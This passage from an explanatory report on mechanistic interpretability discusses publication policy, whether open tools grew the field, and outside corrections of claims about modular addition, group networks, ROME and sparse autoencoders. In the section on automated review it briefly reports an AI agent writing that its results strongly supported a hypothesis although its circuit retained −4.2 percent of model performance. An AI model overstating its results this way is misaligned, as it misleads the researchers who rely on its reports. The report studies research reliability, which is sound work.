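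People disagreed about how serious this is. The same commenter guessed that Anthropic's interpretability team was under substantial pressure to produce insights useful to the rest of the company. Another participant thought the team probably chose its research with almost complete autonomy, and that the company influenced it mainly through hiring and culture. Neither had direct evidence. Even a fully independent team works beside colleagues who train models, and Soares's condition would require the whole company not to use what the team learned.

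### Releasing results in stages

Researchers don't have to choose between secrecy and a conference paper. Hobbhahn and Chan called their own advice, to show riskier results to a few trusted people first, "differential publishing". They listed four audiences, in order of increasing effort and readership:

1. A private document, sent to a small circle of people who will benefit from it and keep it confidential.
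2. A post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, the public sites where they thought the highest proportion of readers cared about alignment.
3. A paper on arXiv, the public preprint server, which academics generally expect before they count something as research.
4. A paper at a major conference, which brings academic reputation and the widest and most mixed readership.

They expected most readers at the later stages to care more about improving AI than about aligning it, though the alignment researchers might read more carefully. For a particular project, they would consider how fundamental its insight is. A basic discovery about neural networks could change architectures or training methods, while a detection technique such as probing rarely does. They advised junior researchers who were unsure to ask someone more senior.

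The four stages overlap, because a forum post can go viral. Hobbhahn and Chan gave the example of Nanda's work on grokking, a model's sudden switch from memorising examples to solving a task in general, which circulated widely among academics after he promoted it on Twitter. The important boundary is between the first stage, a private document, and the second, because a competitor can read a forum post as easily as a conference paper. Later stages mainly change how many people notice the result. Staged release also requires a researcher to judge a result's danger before others have examined it, which is hard if its uses become clear only years later.

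In a comment in early 2023, Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who leads its interpretability research, said that the company decides what to publish "on a case by case basis". It weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of accelerating AI. It doesn't consider any research area safe to publish as a whole, and it has a formal infohazard review for difficult cases.

Olah's procedure does not presume that a new interpretability paper should be published, though Anthropic has also described itself in *Core Views on AI Safety* as releasing a steady stream of safety research. Two people could weigh the benefits and risks of the same draft very differently, so the outcome depends on who weighs them and by what standard.

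Olah declined to describe that standard because he thought a detailed discussion of what Anthropic regards as safe to publish would be irresponsible. His reason makes sense, since a list of findings a company considers dangerous would tell competitors where to look. But without the standard, outsiders can't check the decisions. One participant in *What organizations other than Conjecture have (esp. public) info-hazard policies?*, a short March 2023 discussion, had already remarked that Anthropic's policy was not very public compared with Conjecture's. A company that sells AI models also has commercial reasons to keep useful research to itself, and outsiders can't tell whether it withheld a paper for safety or for profit.

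## Did open release build the field?

When a company holds back a paper, other researchers cannot build on it. Supporters of openness think this loss is large because they credit published articles, free software and shared data with turning interpretability from the work of a few teams into a research field. The order of events fits their account, but it is harder to show that the releases caused the growth, because safety funders, the rise of language models and an older academic tradition might have produced much of it anyway.

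### From the Distill articles to shared tools

Between March 2020 and April 2021, researchers at OpenAI published the Circuits thread, a series of articles in the online publication Distill. They tried to explain image-processing networks as readable features connected by understandable algorithms. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for this approach. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, he wanted to distinguish it from saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected a network's answer and which many researchers had come to doubt.

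Some of the team moved to Anthropic, turned to language models, and opened the Transformer Circuits Thread in December 2021. They wrote that it built heavily on the Distill articles. Distill had gone on hiatus, so they made their own website. Alongside their first paper, they posted exercises, rough video talks and a small library for interactive diagrams. They also described Garcon, the software they used to examine large models.

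Outsiders needed more than a description to run experiments. In 2022 Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom published TransformerLens, a free library that lets users record and change the internal activity of models with public weights. It now supports most common model families, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

The next large wave of work followed Anthropic's October 2023 paper, which used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to extract features from a one-layer transformer. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) say the results inspired a flurry of follow-up work and cite eleven examples, including work from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the non-profit EleutherAI. Some of this wave would probably have come without the Anthropic paper, because Cunningham and colleagues, working outside Anthropic, reported similar results with SAEs at about the same time.

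Training an SAE takes substantial engineering, which several free libraries now handle, including SAELens, published by Bloom and colleagues in 2024. David Chanin, who works on SAELens, has trained and shared dictionaries of features for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3. The library also includes a benchmark of 16,000 artificial features, so researchers can test new SAE designs against a known answer.

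Other releases save users hardware or computing time. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes a library for working with model internals and a shared computing service where researchers can run experiments on open-weight models remotely. Google DeepMind followed Gemma Scope, its collection of ready-trained interpretability tools for Gemma 2, with Gemma Scope 2 for Gemma 3.

The circuit-tracer library, which draws attribution graphs, takes much from earlier releases. Hanna and colleagues built it on TransformerLens, with NNsight as an alternative. Its Gemma transcoders come from Gemma Scope and its viewer from Anthropic's earlier release. If these tools had stayed private, Hanna and colleagues would have had to write or train most of these parts themselves.

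*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes several projects in which other people then extended circuit-tracer or the method behind it. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University added readable attention to the graphs, which addresses the gap that had left "Aunt Sally" partly unexplained. Its version runs on Qwen3-1.7B and indicates why a feature attends from one position to another. Researchers at Meta needed a different kind of transcoder, and one of them helped add support for it. Michael Kenney, who works in the physical sciences and machine learning, used a technique from systems biology to look for small recurring patterns of connections in attribution graphs.

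Some of this did not need the released code. EleutherAI wrote its own open-source implementation of the method at about the same time as Hanna and colleagues, so Anthropic's papers were enough for at least one capable team. The code probably mattered more to people like Kenney, who were unlikely to rebuild the whole method for a side project.

### What people use, and how much of it there is

Neuronpedia provides the most detailed figures on shared material. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created it in 2023. In March 2025 he made its code open source and released 4 terabytes of data, according to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*. By November 2026, Neuronpedia held over 5 terabytes and let visitors search more than 50 million features and other directions. It listed more than thirty releases, and its contributors included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Alibaba, Stanford, Fudan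 and several individuals.

Those figures measure what people supplied, and much of it may have gone unread. The 7,000 attribution graphs that visitors had made by August 2025 are better evidence of demand, though one enthusiast can make hundreds.

Workshops are another measure of the field's growth. *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* announced the first academic workshop under that name, at one of the main machine learning conferences, and called it a "lagging indicator" that the subject was gaining legitimacy. The organisers invited open-source software, datasets and negative results as well as papers. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that the next one, at NeurIPS 2025, drew more than 600 people.

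Paper counts vary widely with how the field is defined. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" and found 3 publications from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024. *Mechanist* (2026) uses a collection of about 13,000 papers and research blogs on the subject. The search misses most research blogs and any work that uses other terms, while the collection includes much research whose authors may never have thought of it as mechanistic.

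Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, offer a more consistent series, based on keywords they extracted from 80,814 papers accepted at five leading AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. Mechanistic interpretability was a topic of 13 papers in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. They suggest it could reach 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027, but their forecasts for any single topic deserve little trust. When they tested the method on earlier data, only 19 of the 71 topics it flagged grew as predicted.

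### Whether other researchers use the work

A field can be large even if its members mostly read each other's work. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) tested whether this was true of interpretability research in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. They built a network of 185,384 papers, made up of every paper published at the two main NLP conferences, ACL and EMNLP, from 2018 to 2023, plus the papers these cited and the papers that cited them. Their category, "interpretability and analysis", includes any research that seeks a deeper understanding of how language systems behave or work inside. The two conferences published 90 such papers in 2020 and 160 in 2023, the fastest growth of any subject area that existed throughout the period.

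The conferences had already sorted their own papers by subject. Mosbach and colleagues sorted the rest with a classifier trained on titles and abstracts, which correctly recognised interpretability papers 78 percent of the time on one test set and 88 percent on another. Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the subject. Interpretability papers also lay on the shortest path between other papers more often than papers in any other area except large language models, which suggests that they connect parts of the literature.

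The team also surveyed 138 people in NLP, 61 percent of whom did not work on interpretability. Of that 61 percent, 60 percent said the field gave them research ideas and 65 percent said it had changed their picture of what models can do. Most respondents agreed that NLP would have progressed more slowly over the previous five years without interpretability findings, but most did not agree that progress would have been impossible. People who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than the others did.

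The evidence from individual papers is also mixed. Of the papers outside interpretability that drew heavily on its ten most-cited works, over a third proposed new methods. But 28 of the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability did not draw heavily on any interpretability work. The most influential models and datasets seem to have come from elsewhere.

The study is good evidence that other researchers read and use published interpretability work. It is weaker evidence about the releases described above, because it leaves out the machine learning conferences, the forums and Anthropic's website, where much of the mechanistic work appeared. The survey may also have attracted people who already liked the subject. Its respondents included many PhD students but only five full professors and one industry practitioner who was not a researcher. The study also has no comparison group, since nobody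 can cite a paper that was kept secret.

### What else could explain the growth

At least four other causes could have produced a larger field, and each predicts a somewhat different pattern.

| Cause | Pattern it predicts |
|---|---|
| Open release of interpretability work | Activity gathers around models and methods that have shared tools, picks up after each release, and includes people with no tie to the group that released them |
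| Safety funding | Activity follows grants and training programmes, and shrinks if the funders leave |
| The language-model boom | Interpretability papers multiply about as fast as language-model papers |
| Open-weight models | Research follows each new downloadable model, whether or not anyone shares interpretability tools for it |
| The older academic tradition | Growth begins before 2020 and continues among people who ignored the mechanistic releases |

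In the older tradition, Saphra and Wiegreffe write, NLP researchers were looking for linguistic structure inside neural networks as early as 2016. These researchers held their first dedicated workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018, and it immediately became one of the most popular at any ACL conference. ACL added interpretability as a main subject area in 2020. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) reviews 337 studies from this tradition on just one question, what language models know about syntax.

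Many methods now common in mechanistic work come from there too. Nanda's 2022 guide to the field credited activation patching to a paper on editing facts in models, but Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its use on neural networks to two papers from 2020. *Understanding AI from the Inside* connects sparse autoencoders to even older work, the sparse coding research of the 1990s.

So a field that studied the internals of language models existed before TransformerLens and would very likely have kept growing. But its researchers also published their papers and much of their code, as academics normally do. The field's growth therefore counts against the claim that a particular set of releases from 2020 onwards created it, but isn't evidence that a secretive field would have grown equally well.

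Public release also did less than it might have, because the mechanistic and NLP communities knew little of each other's work. Until mid-2023, the mechanistic community mostly shared its results on blogs, forums and chat servers, or at workshops that required an invitation. Saphra and Wiegreffe say many NLP researchers didn't know this community existed. Mechanistic researchers repeated work that NLP researchers had already published, and academics complained on social media about people reinventing their methods.

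Downloadable models have probably mattered more to the field's growth than any interpretability tool. *The Grammar of Transformers* covers 2 syntax studies from 2018 and 30 from 2019, the year after Google released the language model BERT with its weights. Researchers studied BERT so intensively that they called the work "BERTology". In 2026 Neuronpedia listed about forty models, mostly from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, which companies released mainly for developers to use.

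Companies that released model weights deserve part of the credit for the field's growth. Outsiders could still have studied those models if interpretability researchers had not published their work, though more slowly and with worse tools. Without released weights, TransformerLens would have had few models to work with.

The language-model boom explains part of the growth, but perhaps not all of it. Khanbayov and Kurban counted 944 papers with a language-model keyword in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Dividing their mechanistic interpretability counts by these totals gives

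$$\frac{13}{944} \approx 1.4\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{100}{3720} \approx 2.7\%$$

so the subject roughly doubled relative to language-model research in two years. Something besides the boom seems to have been at work. But the plain keyword "interpretability" grew only 4.4-fold from its 2022 level, while language-model papers grew more than tenfold. By that broader measure, interpretability fell behind the boom, though it outpaced AI research as a whole.

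Relabelling may reconcile the two results. Saphra and Wiegreffe observed that NLP researchers had started using "mechanistic interpretability" to show that they were part of the conversation, and that work under that name drew more students, grants and attention. Some of the 100 papers in 2025 might have appeared anyway under another name, and Khanbayov and Kurban's counts can't separate new work from renamed work.

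Safety funding is the hardest cause to separate from openness because it paid for so many of the releases. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that charities linked to effective altruism have given millions in grants for mechanistic interpretability. They also identify MATS, a programme that trains newcomers in AI safety research, as an important way into the field since 2021. MATS reports that a participant in its 2024 summer programme co-founded Decode Research. Decode Research, Anthropic, Open Philanthropy and the Long Term Future Fund now support Neuronpedia. Hanna and his co-author Mateusz Piotrowski worked on circuit-tracer as Anthropic fellows.

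If funders had supported the same number of people but asked them to keep their tools private, the grantees would presumably still have done research. But Alibaba, Meta and Fudan, which are not obvious recipients of safety grants, would have had less to build on. Openness therefore seems to have spread the work beyond the people safety funders paid, though it is less clear whether it made that group larger. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that the AI safety community may one day lose interest in mechanistic interpretability and withdraw its funding. If outside use of the shared tools continued after that, it would be good evidence that the releases had an effect independent of the funding.

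The best available clue is the shortage of circuit research, which Hanna and colleagues blamed on a lack of software. At the time, there was abundant work using SAEs and similar dictionaries and many free libraries for training them, but very few libraries for finding circuits. Both kinds of work had the same funders, open models and excitement about language models, so the supply of software explains the difference more easily than any of those factors.

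A lack of software may not fully explain the shortage of circuit research. Finding circuits is harder than training dictionaries and requires finished ones, so it would have lagged anyway. People may also have written fewer circuit libraries because fewer people wanted them. And Hanna and colleagues were introducing a circuit library, which gave them a reason to blame the shortage on software.

A proper test would compare two similar open models, of which only one received shared tools. If $Y$ is the number of studies of a model by people outside the group that made the tools, the estimated effect is

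$$\Delta = (Y_{\text{after}} - Y_{\text{before}})_{\text{tools}} - (Y_{\text{after}} - Y_{\text{before}})_{\text{no tools}}$$

The second bracket removes growth that would have happened without the tools, including growth from funding and the boom. A natural case would be Gemma 2 before and after the release of Gemma Scope. $\Delta$ could still overstate the tools' effect if researchers simply switched from the comparison model to Gemma, leaving the total amount of research unchanged. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for interpretability, although economists have made similar ones for inventions that governments kept secret in wartime.

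The strongest case so far that open release helped is fairly narrow. Shared tools influenced which models and methods people studied, and they let some people take part who otherwise would not have. But these tools did not build the field alone, since BERT, Llama and Gemma also contributed, as did academics who had started earlier.

### More papers without more knowledge

Hobbhahn and Chan wanted more people in the field because they expected alignment to take many researchers. Growth helps with that only if the newcomers make discoveries, but the number of papers may also rise because some rediscover results from 2019 or relabel other work as interpretability.

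*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) examines 138 studies. Eight are mainly about linguistic functions, or 15 including those that cover them as a secondary topic. The survey warns against counting these as 15 independent mechanisms and states that its totals do not establish the quality of the research.

*Position* (2026) addresses quality more directly, arguing that mechanistic interpretability papers must disclose the assumptions their causal claims depend on. It audits ten papers for these disclosures, including Anthropic's 2023 SAE paper and *Scaling Monosemanticity*, two of the works that later researchers built on most eagerly. When a field grows around a few shared methods, a weakness in one can affect all the work that uses it, so fast growth may make errors harder to remove.

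Shared data has the same problem. In November 2026 Neuronpedia announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models, with 1.3 million explanations from its community. Hanna and colleagues consider the best way to evaluate such explanations an open question. A large collection of unchecked labels is still useful for finding candidates to test, but its size is weak evidence of how well anyone understands the models.

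People who know the field well share some of these doubts. When Mosbach and colleagues asked what was missing from interpretability research, a quarter of the answers mentioned the lack of a big picture or a unified understanding, and one in ten mentioned the lack of agreement on which methods are trustworthy. But some survey respondents had gained research ideas and changed their minds about what models can do, so the field had given them more than a longer list of papers. Some also objected to judging interpretability by its usefulness, because they valued understanding models for its own sake.

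As AI systems do more of the work, the gap between how much the field produces and how much it knows will probably widen. Lin and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that building an interpretability tool or starting a project often takes a few dollars and a well-written prompt, and that the results are hard to find and poorly organised. They responded with Interpretability Explorer, a public map to which anyone can add tools, papers and attempted replications. Researchers can use it to check whether someone has already tried an idea, but they still have to judge for themselves whether the earlier result is right.

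## Outsiders who corrected published claims

Several well-known interpretability claims changed after people outside the original team tested them. Four cases from 2023 to 2025 concern small networks that do arithmetic, a method for editing facts, a common way of testing explanations, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The critics were outsiders only in that they had not written the papers they tested. Many were established interpretability researchers, and Neel Nanda was among both the critics and the original researchers.

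### How a small network adds

Modular addition wraps round, as on a clock, where 8 + 6 = 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30 percent of the possible pairs. The network soon memorised those pairs but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose sharply to nearly 100 percent. The researchers write in their abstract that they "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm the network learned.

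According to their account, the network places each number on a circle, with *a* at the angle *wa*, where *w* is a multiple of 2π/113. It then adds the two angles using school trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Finally, the network scores every candidate answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is largest when *c* is correct. It does this on five circles at once, each with a different *w*, and the five waves reinforce one another only at the correct answer.

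The evidence was strong for this network. A formula built from the five waves explained 95 percent of the variation in its output scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, and removing all the others improved it slightly.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, asked whether other networks learn the same method, which they called the Clock. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. Model B had ordinary attention, while Model A had attention fixed to give every position the same weight. Fixing the attention matters because the Clock has to multiply quantities from the two inputs, and attention is the part of the network that can easily do so.

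Model A also learned to add, and it also arranged the numbers on circles. But Zhong and colleagues found that it averaged the two points and worked out which slice of the circle the midpoint fell in, so they named the method the Pizza. It requires only absolute values, which an MLP can compute easily. The two methods give slightly different scores:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

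The extra factor depends on how far apart the inputs are. If *a* and *b* lie on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is near the centre, where the slices meet. The network can then barely distinguish one slice from another, a weakness the Clock does not have.

When the researchers isolated one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in Model A's scores, and the Clock formula about 75 percent. Model A also failed at particular distances between the inputs, as the Pizza formula predicts. It got 33 percent of sums right with one circle and 91 percent with three, because the circles fail at different distances.

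Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention between the two extremes. Networks switched fairly abruptly from the Pizza to the Clock as attention grew stronger, and wider networks needed stronger attention before they switched. Model B used the Clock, so the original finding held for an ordinary transformer trained with a different modulus, but it did not extend to networks whose attention was too weak.

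They also found many networks that used neither method. Only 34 percent of their one-layer networks arranged numbers in clean circles, as did 6 to 12 percent of networks with two to four layers. Nanda and colleagues had reported broadly consistent results for networks of different depths. The two findings don't directly conflict, since many of Zhong's networks had weakened attention, but a reader of the earlier paper could easily have expected the Clock to be more common.

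Later work confirmed the Pizza method and then reinterpreted it. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), a study of how such networks learn during training, also found the method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) compared a saved copy of Model A with a Clock network. Despite their low-level differences, both networks appeared to carry out much the same abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which is a result in number theory that identifies a number by its remainders. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and only the right answer is in all the sets.

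Nanda and colleagues' account of training has held up better than their account of the algorithm. They found that the general method forms gradually while accuracy on unseen pairs stays low, and that the sudden jump comes when the network discards what it memorised. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still treats this as the most complete demonstration that internal measurements can track a mechanism before behaviour changes. It adds that an explanation based on competition between memorising and generalising circuits correctly predicted two new effects, including "ungrokking", in which a network that had learned the general method loses it.

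### Two explanations of one network

In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Nanda extended the modular addition work to other groups. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone. The group S5, for example, consists of the 120 ways to reorder five objects. The network receives two reorderings and has to predict the result of performing one after the other. Chughtai and his co-authors claimed that it turns each reordering into a matrix, multiplies the matrices and converts the product back into a reordering. Addition by angles would be a special case, since a rotation can be written as a matrix.

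Dashiell Stander and colleagues repeated the experiment for S5 and S6, the corresponding group for six objects. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), they write that they "recreated precisely" the earlier set-up but "came to different conclusions". They thought the network relied on cosets, which are sets of related reorderings, such as all those that move the first object to third place.

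Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied the same kind of network and found structure that both teams had missed. The matrices do appear, but they only reorder a small, fixed set of vectors. For S5, one such set is five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, and reordering the five objects reorders the vectors in the same way. The matrix and block explanations therefore describe the same mechanism.

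Wu and colleagues tested explanations with a method by Jason Gross and colleagues, rather than asking readers to judge which looked best. They wrote a program that takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation and calculates an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. A wrong explanation can make the guarantee useless but not false. Trying all 14,400 pairs gives the exact accuracy, so the test supports an explanation only if it gives a good guarantee with less computation.

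With their explanation, the team could guarantee a network's accuracy about three times as fast as by trying every pair, and for 45 percent of the S5 networks the guaranteed accuracy was at least 95 percent. With only the earlier explanations, they could not get a useful guarantee. The result is still partial, because the other networks fell short of 95 percent, and the team called it a step towards unifying the two accounts. Chan had also co-authored the paper that introduced the method used to show that his earlier explanation was incomplete.

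Lan and colleagues open their case for public auditing with these contradictory papers, so the two papers shouldn't count as a separate example. Lan and colleagues blame the teams' methods for the conflict, but the task and architecture were the same, and Stander's team had copied the set-up. The teams differed mainly in how they analysed the networks. This makes the case more troubling, because two competent groups studied the same thing and each found evidence for its own explanation. Lan and colleagues also cite work arguing that several distinct circuits can match one behaviour equally well.

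### Where a fact sits and where to change it

In 2022, Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues introduced ROME, a method that changes a single fact in a language model by altering the weights of one layer. They chose the layer with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They scrambled the subject's name in a prompt with noise so that the model lost the answer, then restored the original activity at one place at a time and scored each place by how much this improved the model's answer. MLPs in the middle layers scored high while the model processed the end of the subject's name. Meng and colleagues concluded that those layers store facts, and when they edited there, the model's answers changed as intended.

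In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether causal tracing helps choose which layers to edit. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, an edit should work best in the layers with the highest tracing scores for that fact. They edited many facts in many layers and compared the success of each edit with the tracing score. For the standard task of replacing one fact with another, the scores were not useful for choosing which layer to edit, and edits often succeeded in layers that tracing had not identified.

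Hase and colleagues then tried other versions of the task, including erasing a fact or making the model more confident in one. In one version the tracing scores helped predict whether an edit would succeed, but knowing which layer had been edited predicted it far better. They suggested that a better understanding of how a model works may not always show how to change it.

This is the closest of the four cases to a reversal. ROME still edits facts, and causal tracing still shows that restoring certain activity restores the answer, but researchers could no longer assume that the tracing result explained why the edits worked. To find this out, the critics needed the model weights, the editing code and the set of test facts, all of which were available. A reader with only the ROME paper would have seen a plausible argument followed by successful edits, with nothing obviously wrong.

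### When patching misleads

Later in 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Nanda offered an explanation for this puzzle while criticising a different technique. Researchers had begun to patch only one direction within a layer's activity, on the theory that a single direction might hold a single concept. If the patch changed the output as expected, they took this as evidence that the model used that direction to represent the concept.

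A very small network shows how that can go wrong. Suppose that it has three internal values and one output:

$$h_1 = x, \quad h_2 = 0, \quad h_3 = x, \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The network passes its input *x* to the output through $h_3$. It ignores $h_1$, and $h_2$ is always zero. Now run it on a second input, $x'$, and copy into the first run only the part of the activity that lies along the direction combining $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally. This raises $h_2$ by $(x'-x)/2$, and the output becomes

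$$y = 2 \cdot \frac{x'-x}{2} + x = x'$$

The patch worked perfectly, even though the network never uses that direction to pass on its input. The patch took a value that differed between the runs but that the network does not use, and fed it into a normally inactive pathway.

Makelov and his co-authors found the same effect in real language models. One of their tests used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a model should complete with "Mary". Earlier researchers had published a circuit of 26 attention heads that GPT-2 uses for this task, which provided independent evidence of where the information should be. Patching a direction at a location consistent with that circuit gave a sound result, but patching one in an MLP layer gave a misleading one. They also linked misleading patches to edits like ROME's, which might explain why editing a fact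 can succeed in a layer that doesn't store it.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, who included developers of a leading method for finding such directions, replied in January 2024. They argued that Makelov's definition of an illusion was too broad because it also covered explanations that most people would find satisfactory. They attributed the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov's team had trained and evaluated the directions, but thought the examples had advanced the field.

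The exchange did not settle the disagreement. The three-value example is simple algebra, and it proves that a successful patch is not sufficient evidence by itself. It is less clear how often real studies are misled this way, because the answer depends on the definition the two sides disputed. Researchers can reduce the risk by checking a direction against other evidence about the circuit, as Makelov's team did. Since both teams worked on public models, readers could examine the disputed cases themselves.

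### Sparse autoencoders against simple tests

Most early papers evaluated an SAE by how well it reconstructed a model's activations and how interpretable its features looked. In early 2025, several groups ran more demanding tests.

Some compared SAEs with simpler methods. Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues trained probes on 113 classification datasets, under difficult conditions such as scarce data and wrong labels, where SAEs' meaningful features ought to help. SAE-based probes sometimes helped on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary probes brought no consistent gain. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues built AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in a model's activity and for steering the model. Prompting steered the model better than every other method they tested, and SAEs were not competitive at either task.

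Thomas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers whose weights were random numbers. An automated scoring system rated the features about as interpretable as those from trained networks, even though a random network has learned nothing and should contain little to interpret. Researchers had used the same kind of check on saliency maps in 2018, and Lan and colleagues now list omitting it as a common fault in interpretability studies.

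Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values for training. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features for a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features were shared between seeds. They concluded that an SAE is a useful way to divide up a model's activity, but that nobody should treat its features as a complete list of what the model really uses.

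Later work addressed some of these criticisms. Dana Arad and colleagues reported that many features respond to a concept in the input but have little effect on the output. Once they discarded those features, steering with SAEs improved two- or threefold and became competitive with methods trained on labelled examples. Xiangchen Song and colleagues showed that SAEs trained from different seeds could agree much more closely with suitable design choices. Heap's team revised their own paper to stress that the usual scores cannot be used to distinguish a trained network from a random one, which is mainly a criticism of the scores.

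The work on probes has not had such a clear answer. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda led, had released Gemma Scope. In March 2025 the team reported that simple probes were better than SAEs at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and said it would make SAE research a lower priority. Nanda also co-authored the study with 113 datasets. So some of the most damaging evidence came from people who had invested heavily in the method, which makes it harder to dismiss as hostility.

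These results don't contradict Anthropic's report that turning up the Golden Gate Bridge feature made Claude talk about the bridge. Researchers tested whether SAEs do such tasks better than methods that need less compute, and whether SAE features are the model's own units. Heap's test needed only an open scoring system and a network that anyone could generate. The comparisons with probes and prompts took much less compute because other people had already trained and released the SAEs.

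### How typical the cases are

The four cases can't show what proportion of interpretability claims are wrong, because people searching for corrections will find the striking ones, and a critic who repeats an experiment and gets the same result has little to publish. Studies that check a set of papers, or test one paper thoroughly whatever the outcome, are better evidence.

In the broadest check so far, *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) used their automated reviewer, MechEvalAgent, to examine 30 pieces of interpretability research for consistency, reproducibility and generality. The system, which Chenhao Tan described in 2025, read the documentation, ran the code and answered a checklist. It found at least one reproducibility failure in over 90 percent of the projects and at least one consistency problem in 80 percent.

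Those figures make the published literature look worse than it is, because only ten of the 30 projects were by human researchers. AI agents produced the other twenty, including ten attempts to repeat known findings, such as Nanda's on modular addition. Flaws in those attempts are the agents' errors and don't discredit the original findings. One agent wrote that its results strongly supported a hypothesis, although its proposed circuit retained −4.2 percent of the model's performance.

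The standard was also strict. A project passed an item only if it passed in all three runs, and one of the code checks was for unnecessary repetition, which doesn't affect whether a finding is true. Human reviewers disagreed with the system about repetition more often than about almost anything else. On average, the human-written projects passed 79 percent of the items.

Some failures in human-written work were more serious. One project on removing concepts from a model lacked the code for its probing experiments and its tests against attacks. Another included a notebook that would not open because of a syntax error. Four of the ten projects did not report statistical uncertainty adequately. The ROME code was among the ten, but Bai and colleagues don't name any particular fault in it.

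The ten projects are not a fair sample of the field either. All of them had public code, so their authors were probably more careful than average. David Bau, a co-creator of ROME, co-authored seven of the ten papers, so the results partly reflect the habits of one laboratory and its collaborators.

Bai and colleagues also tested how much the code helped with the checking. The full system agreed with human reviewers on more than 80 percent of the judgements. Versions that could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it, agreed on about 45 percent and reported too many failures. The human reviewers were three of the paper's authors, one per project, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The large gap still suggests that reviewers cannot judge well from a paper alone whether the work is reliable.

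A thorough test of a paper by Francesco Ortu and colleagues produced a more useful verdict. The paper studied how models choose between a known fact and a false statement in the prompt. Given "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", a model may answer "Apple" from memory or copy "Google". Ortu's team found that a few attention heads largely determined which answer the model gave.

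In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) used the released code and data to reproduce the main findings on GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B, two models from the original study. They also found that the data included prompts the models got wrong, although Ortu's team had said that they kept only prompts to which the model knew the right answer. GPT-2 small answered only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts correctly, and Pythia 9,137. The main results held after Dotsinski and colleagues built properly filtered datasets, but they found no support in Pythia for the claim that facts are stored at the subject's position.

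The findings were weaker outside the original setting. In Llama 3.1 8B, a newer and slightly larger model, the heads were much less specialised. Rephrasing the second sentence as a question made models less likely to copy the false answer. Over half the GPT-2 prompts were about vehicles or computers, and changing the chosen heads had little effect on subjects that were rare in the data. Including failed runs, the study took about 100 hours on one data-centre chip, which a university group can afford.

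### Overturned or narrowed

These critics usually found that a result held for fewer models or tasks than readers had supposed, or that it didn't support the conclusion drawn from it. The Clock algorithm was real but depended on attention. The two accounts of the group networks each described part of the mechanism. Causal tracing restored the answer but didn't show where to edit the model. Hardly any of the critics showed that an original experiment gave a different result when repeated as described.

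Depending on how a claim is used, narrowing it can matter as much as overturning it. The Pizza doesn't affect the claim that a given network uses the Clock, but it gives developers a direct reason not to assume that a mechanism found in one model will be present in the next, since changing how a single component worked was enough to produce another method.

Researchers have few rules for deciding how far a finding should generalize. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that even calling two circuits "the same" is ambiguous. It could mean that they do the same job, appear at the same point in training, sit in similar places, connect to other parts in similar ways, or occupy similar regions of weight space.

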